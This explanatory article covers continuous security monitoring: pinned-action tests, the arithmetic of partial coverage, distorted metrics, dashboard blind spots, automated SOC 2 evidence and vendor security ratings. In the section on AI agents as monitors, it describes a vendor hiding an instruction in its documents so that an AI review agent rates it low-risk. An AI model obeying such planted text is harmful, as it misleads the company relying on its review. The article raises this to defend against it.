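Some alerts will be false. A container image has a 64-character hash, so a test that expects 40 will reject an image that an engineer has pinned correctly. The test may also flag archived repositories, which can't run their workflows, or calls to the company's own shared workflows, which the company may be content to make by branch name. The team should write these exceptions into the test, since owners who get many pointless alerts will probably start to ignore real ones.

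The test also doesn't cover what a pinned action downloads while it runs. It can miss a commit hash that comes from a stranger's fork of the project, because GitHub stores a public project and its forks together. A stricter test would confirm that the commit is on one of the project's own branches.

GitHub can refuse to run any workflow that uses an unpinned action. This is better than an alert, which arrives after someone has added the unpinned action to the file. The monitoring program then only has to check that the setting is still on.

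### Why 98% coverage isn't enough

Suppose a company has N machines and a share c of them have a waiting period. When a bad release appears, each unprotected machine has a chance q of installing it. One unprotected machine escapes with probability 1 − q. There are N(1 − c) of them, so if they behave independently, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − q)^(N(1 − c))

With 5,000 machines and q at 1%, the results are:

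| Coverage | Unprotected machines | Chance of at least one infection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 99% |
| 98% | 100 | 63% |
| 99% | 50 | 39% |
| 99.8% | 10 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 5% |

Even with 98% on its report, the company is more likely than not to have an infection, though a manager who sees that figure might reasonably move on to another problem. Five such releases in a year would raise the chance of an infection to 99%.

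In practice, the machines' infection risks aren't independent. Engineers on one team work on the same project and install the same packages, often within minutes of each other. If the 100 unprotected machines belonged to ten teams of ten, and each team always installed the same things, the chance of any infection would fall from 63% to about 10%. But an infection would then hit all ten of a team's machines, and the average number of infected machines would still be one.

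The unprotected machines aren't a random selection either. Some belong to engineers who turned off the waiting period because they kept needing new packages, and those engineers are more likely to install a bad one. If q were 3% for the 100 unprotected machines, the chance of at least one infection would be 95%.

The formula also counts all machines equally. OpenAI had only two known unprotected devices in the TanStack attack, but both had access to internal source code. A company should list its unprotected machines by what they can access, starting with those that can publish software or read signing keys.

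### Measures worth tracking

Coverage is one of a few numbers that a security team can usefully watch from week to week. Each of them can look better than it should:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Protected machines divided by all machines that can reach company code | Machines missing from the list |
| Time to revoke an exposed credential | Time from the leak until a login with the old credential fails | Leaving out credentials that still work |
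| Age of unpatched flaws | Days since the fix came out, for the oldest flaws as well as the typical one | Systems that nobody scans |
| Vendors overdue for review | Number overdue, separately for each rank | Counting a cloud host the same as a caterer |
| Exceptions still open | Number past their end date | Renewing an exception without looking at it |

The time to revoke a credential is the easiest metric to get wrong. Suppose a company leaks ten keys, revokes nine within two hours and forgets the tenth, as LiteLLM forgot its master key. An average of only the closed cases would be less than two hours, even though the tenth key keeps working for months. The report should therefore also show the age of the oldest open case.

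Some evidence supports monitoring how quickly a company patches. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* examined data from Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. According to Bitsight, 14 of its measures correlated significantly with incidents, and patching speed ranked first. This doesn't prove faster patching prevents incidents, since companies that patch quickly probably do other things well too.

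### What a dashboard can miss

Monitoring tools usually show their results on a dashboard, with green for a passed test. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) says these tools are good at checking settings on the systems on their list, but warns that somebody still has to find out whether the list includes all the relevant systems. If the company with 5,000 machines and 98% coverage had another 100 unprotected laptops missing from its list, the dashboard would still show 98%, but the chance of an infection would be 87%. Comparing the list with sign-in records would reveal most of the missing laptops, because their owners still have to log in.

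Settings can also change between tests. KPMG gives the example of an administrator, who can switch off branch protection, the rules about who may change a project's main code, and then switch it on again. In the second of the year's two attacks on LiteLLM, the intruder began altering the release process on 21 October, about an hour and a half before publishing the malicious version 1.107.0. An hourly test of the release rules would have run at least once in that time, but a daily test would have had about a 6% chance of running. An alert triggered by the change itself would be quicker than either test.

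Tools may also check that a control exists when the company needs to know whether it works. KPMG describes an auditor who inspects a single security alert, which shows that the company has an alerting system but not that anyone dealt with the other alerts that year. Similarly, a program might look for a waiting period in pnpm's settings, find the number 7 and pass the laptop, although pnpm would wait only seven minutes.

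Some evidence comes from the system being tested. A laptop that reports its own settings may keep reporting good ones after an intruder takes control of it. The data can also be wrong without an intruder. Pierce (2022), an auditor, notes in *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* that an automation tool may keep displaying old results after its connection to a company's systems breaks, and that people can easily edit the spreadsheet files some tools export.

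A company can avoid many of these problems by testing the result directly. To check the waiting period, it could publish a harmless new package and have every laptop try to install it with each tool its engineers use. A protected laptop will block the installation. If the installation succeeds, the package can report the laptop's name to the security team. This test would catch the seven-minute mistake, a broken connection and an engineer who had switched the setting off, but it wouldn't reach a laptop missing from the list.

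### Automated evidence in an audit

The same tools supply evidence to SOC 2 auditors, and the AICPA worries that some auditors accept it too readily. In February 2026, members of its SOC 2 Working Group warned in the Journal of Accountancy that pressure to work quickly could lead firms to tick boxes instead of examining a company's security closely. The article adds that a rushed or overly automated report may rely too much on inquiry, which means taking the client's word for something the auditor should have tested. In May, Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, told the journal that "some firms are leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

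The AICPA's *Effect of the use of software tools on SOC 2® examinations* (2026) accepts that the tools may make the work more efficient. The audit firm Linford & Co, summarising guidance the AICPA first issued in 2021, says that an auditor can't rely on the tool alone and should also check a sample of its results and examine controls that it doesn't cover. Some contracts make these checks harder. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's ethics staff have warned about terms that require the auditor to pay the toolmaker for access to evidence.

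The toolmakers reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, but this doesn't answer the complaint about testing. One of them, Drata, had already conceded the main point in January, before the working group's warning. Its *SOC 2 Audit Integrity* (2026) says that automation "can't generate assurance on its own" and that auditors must still choose samples and test controls. Drata also says it has never bundled audits with its software. It has a commercial reason to draw this line, since it competes with companies that promise faster reports, but its position leaves little disagreement about the principle.

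The disagreement is over what auditors do in practice, and the allegations against Delve are the extreme case. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes a security adviser who believes that hundreds of companies accepted pre-filled evidence. Delve disputes a related claim that it steered customers to a few audit firms.

Good automated evidence can be much better than a sample. An auditor who checks 25 laptops can easily miss the few that lack a setting, while a tool that reads every laptop should find them all. The auditor's time is then better spent testing the tool. She could read the settings on ten laptops herself and compare them with the dashboard. She could also ask how the tool got its list of laptops and what it shows when one stops reporting.

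### AI agents as monitors

Software companies now sell AI agents for this work. Vanta, for instance, advertises agents that handle compliance tasks and vendor risk, and automated tests that run every hour. There seems to be no good public evidence from 2026 on how often such agents miss a failed control or raise a false alarm. A company could measure both in a small test by planting 20 failures among 1,000 working controls, then counting how many failures its agent misses and how many working controls it reports as failed.

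A few lines of ordinary code can check a rule like the one about commit hashes and will give the same answer every time, so an agent is unnecessary there. Agents make more sense for reviewing documents. An agent could read a hundred vendors' audit reports in an afternoon, list every exception and note where a report contradicts the vendor's questionnaire answers. An employee could then check the passages the agent cites.

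Using an agent to review vendor evidence carries a risk because the vendor writes much of what the agent reads. Somebody could hide an instruction in a document to rate the vendor as low-risk. The agent should therefore be allowed to read evidence but not to approve vendors or close alerts. It also shouldn't hold powerful credentials, given what happened when an intruder got into LiteLLM's agent system.

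### Watching vendors from outside

A developer can't usually run tests inside a vendor's systems, so it has to watch for outward signs, some of which are simple to follow. A script can save each important vendor's subprocessor list every day and report any changes. Breach notices should go to an address that several people read, because a notice sent to an employee who has left may sit unopened. The developer should also follow security news about its vendors, since it may never get a notice. Elastic, for example, didn't get one after the Salesloft Drift break-in.

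Many companies also buy security ratings. As Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, a rating company checks what anyone can see from the internet, such as a vendor's mail settings, encryption and exposed services, and combines the results into a score using a secret formula. Demand comes partly from regulation. The European Union's law on financial firms (DORA) requires banks to monitor the risk from their technology suppliers continuously, so a bank that relies on an AI developer may well watch that developer's rating.

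The rating companies say that their scores predict breaches. Hanad and colleagues cite Bitsight's figure that companies at the bottom of its scale are five times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach as those near the top. SecurityScorecard says that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. SecurityScorecard (2024) describes fitting its scores to 16,583 breaches and an equal number of cases without one. If the company calculated the ratio from the same breaches, it probably overstates how well the scores predict new ones.

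Even an accurate ratio can mislead a buyer. If 1% of A-grade companies had a breach in a given year, about 14% of F-grade companies would, which leaves about 86% without one.

Academic studies also find a limited link between weak controls and security incidents. *Risky Business* (Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data on nearly 37,000 organisations from Bitsight, where Jacobs worked. It found that badly configured encryption and peer-to-peer file sharing were associated with higher rates of botnet infection, in which criminals control a computer remotely. Botnet infection is a different problem from the theft of a customer's data.

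Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, tried to identify which organisations had suffered a cyber incident from only the technologies on their websites. They trained a model on 1,013 features, such as which content system a site used and how many visitor trackers it had. When set to flag 10% of the organisations without a known incident, the model correctly flagged between 60.5% and 78% of those with one, depending on the source of the incident reports.

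Those rates are less impressive when applied to a list of vendors. Suppose a developer has 200 vendors and four will have an incident this year. At those rates, the model would flag two or three of the four, along with about 20 vendors that won't have one. The real result might be worse. The researchers collected the website data after identifying the victims, so their main test sorted past victims from other organisations rather than forecasting incidents. The model also did less well when they trained it on one set of incidents and tested it on another. Karir works for a risk-analytics company, which has an interest in such models.

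The study is more convincing about a gap in older ratings. A rating company can learn little from scanning internet addresses about a small firm that rents all its computers from Amazon or Google, because the addresses belong to the cloud company. Many labelling firms and AI start-ups probably do this. Such a vendor may get a high rating only because the scans found little to assess.

Rating companies also disagree with each other. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared several companies' scores for one university and found that they "do not entirely converge". Hanad and colleagues call this substantial disagreement, which is stronger than the original wording, and one university is a small sample. Still, if a developer's contracts require a minimum score, whether a vendor meets it may depend on which rating company the developer uses.

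A vendor facing such a condition also has a reason to first repair whatever the rating company can see. Hanad and colleagues built their system because organisations want to know which repairs will raise their score, and by how much. Some of those repairs will improve security, but a vendor could spend a month on its mail settings while an old publishing token stays in its pipeline.

*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) calls outside ratings an "approximate signal" because they miss much of what happens inside a company. In the incidents at AI developers' vendors, a scan of Context.ai's website would not have shown that it held a token to a Vercel employee's Google account, and a scan of Mercor's would not have shown how soon it installed new packages. A sudden drop in a vendor's rating is still a good reason to call the vendor and ask what changed, but the yearly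 review remains necessary even when the rating stays high.
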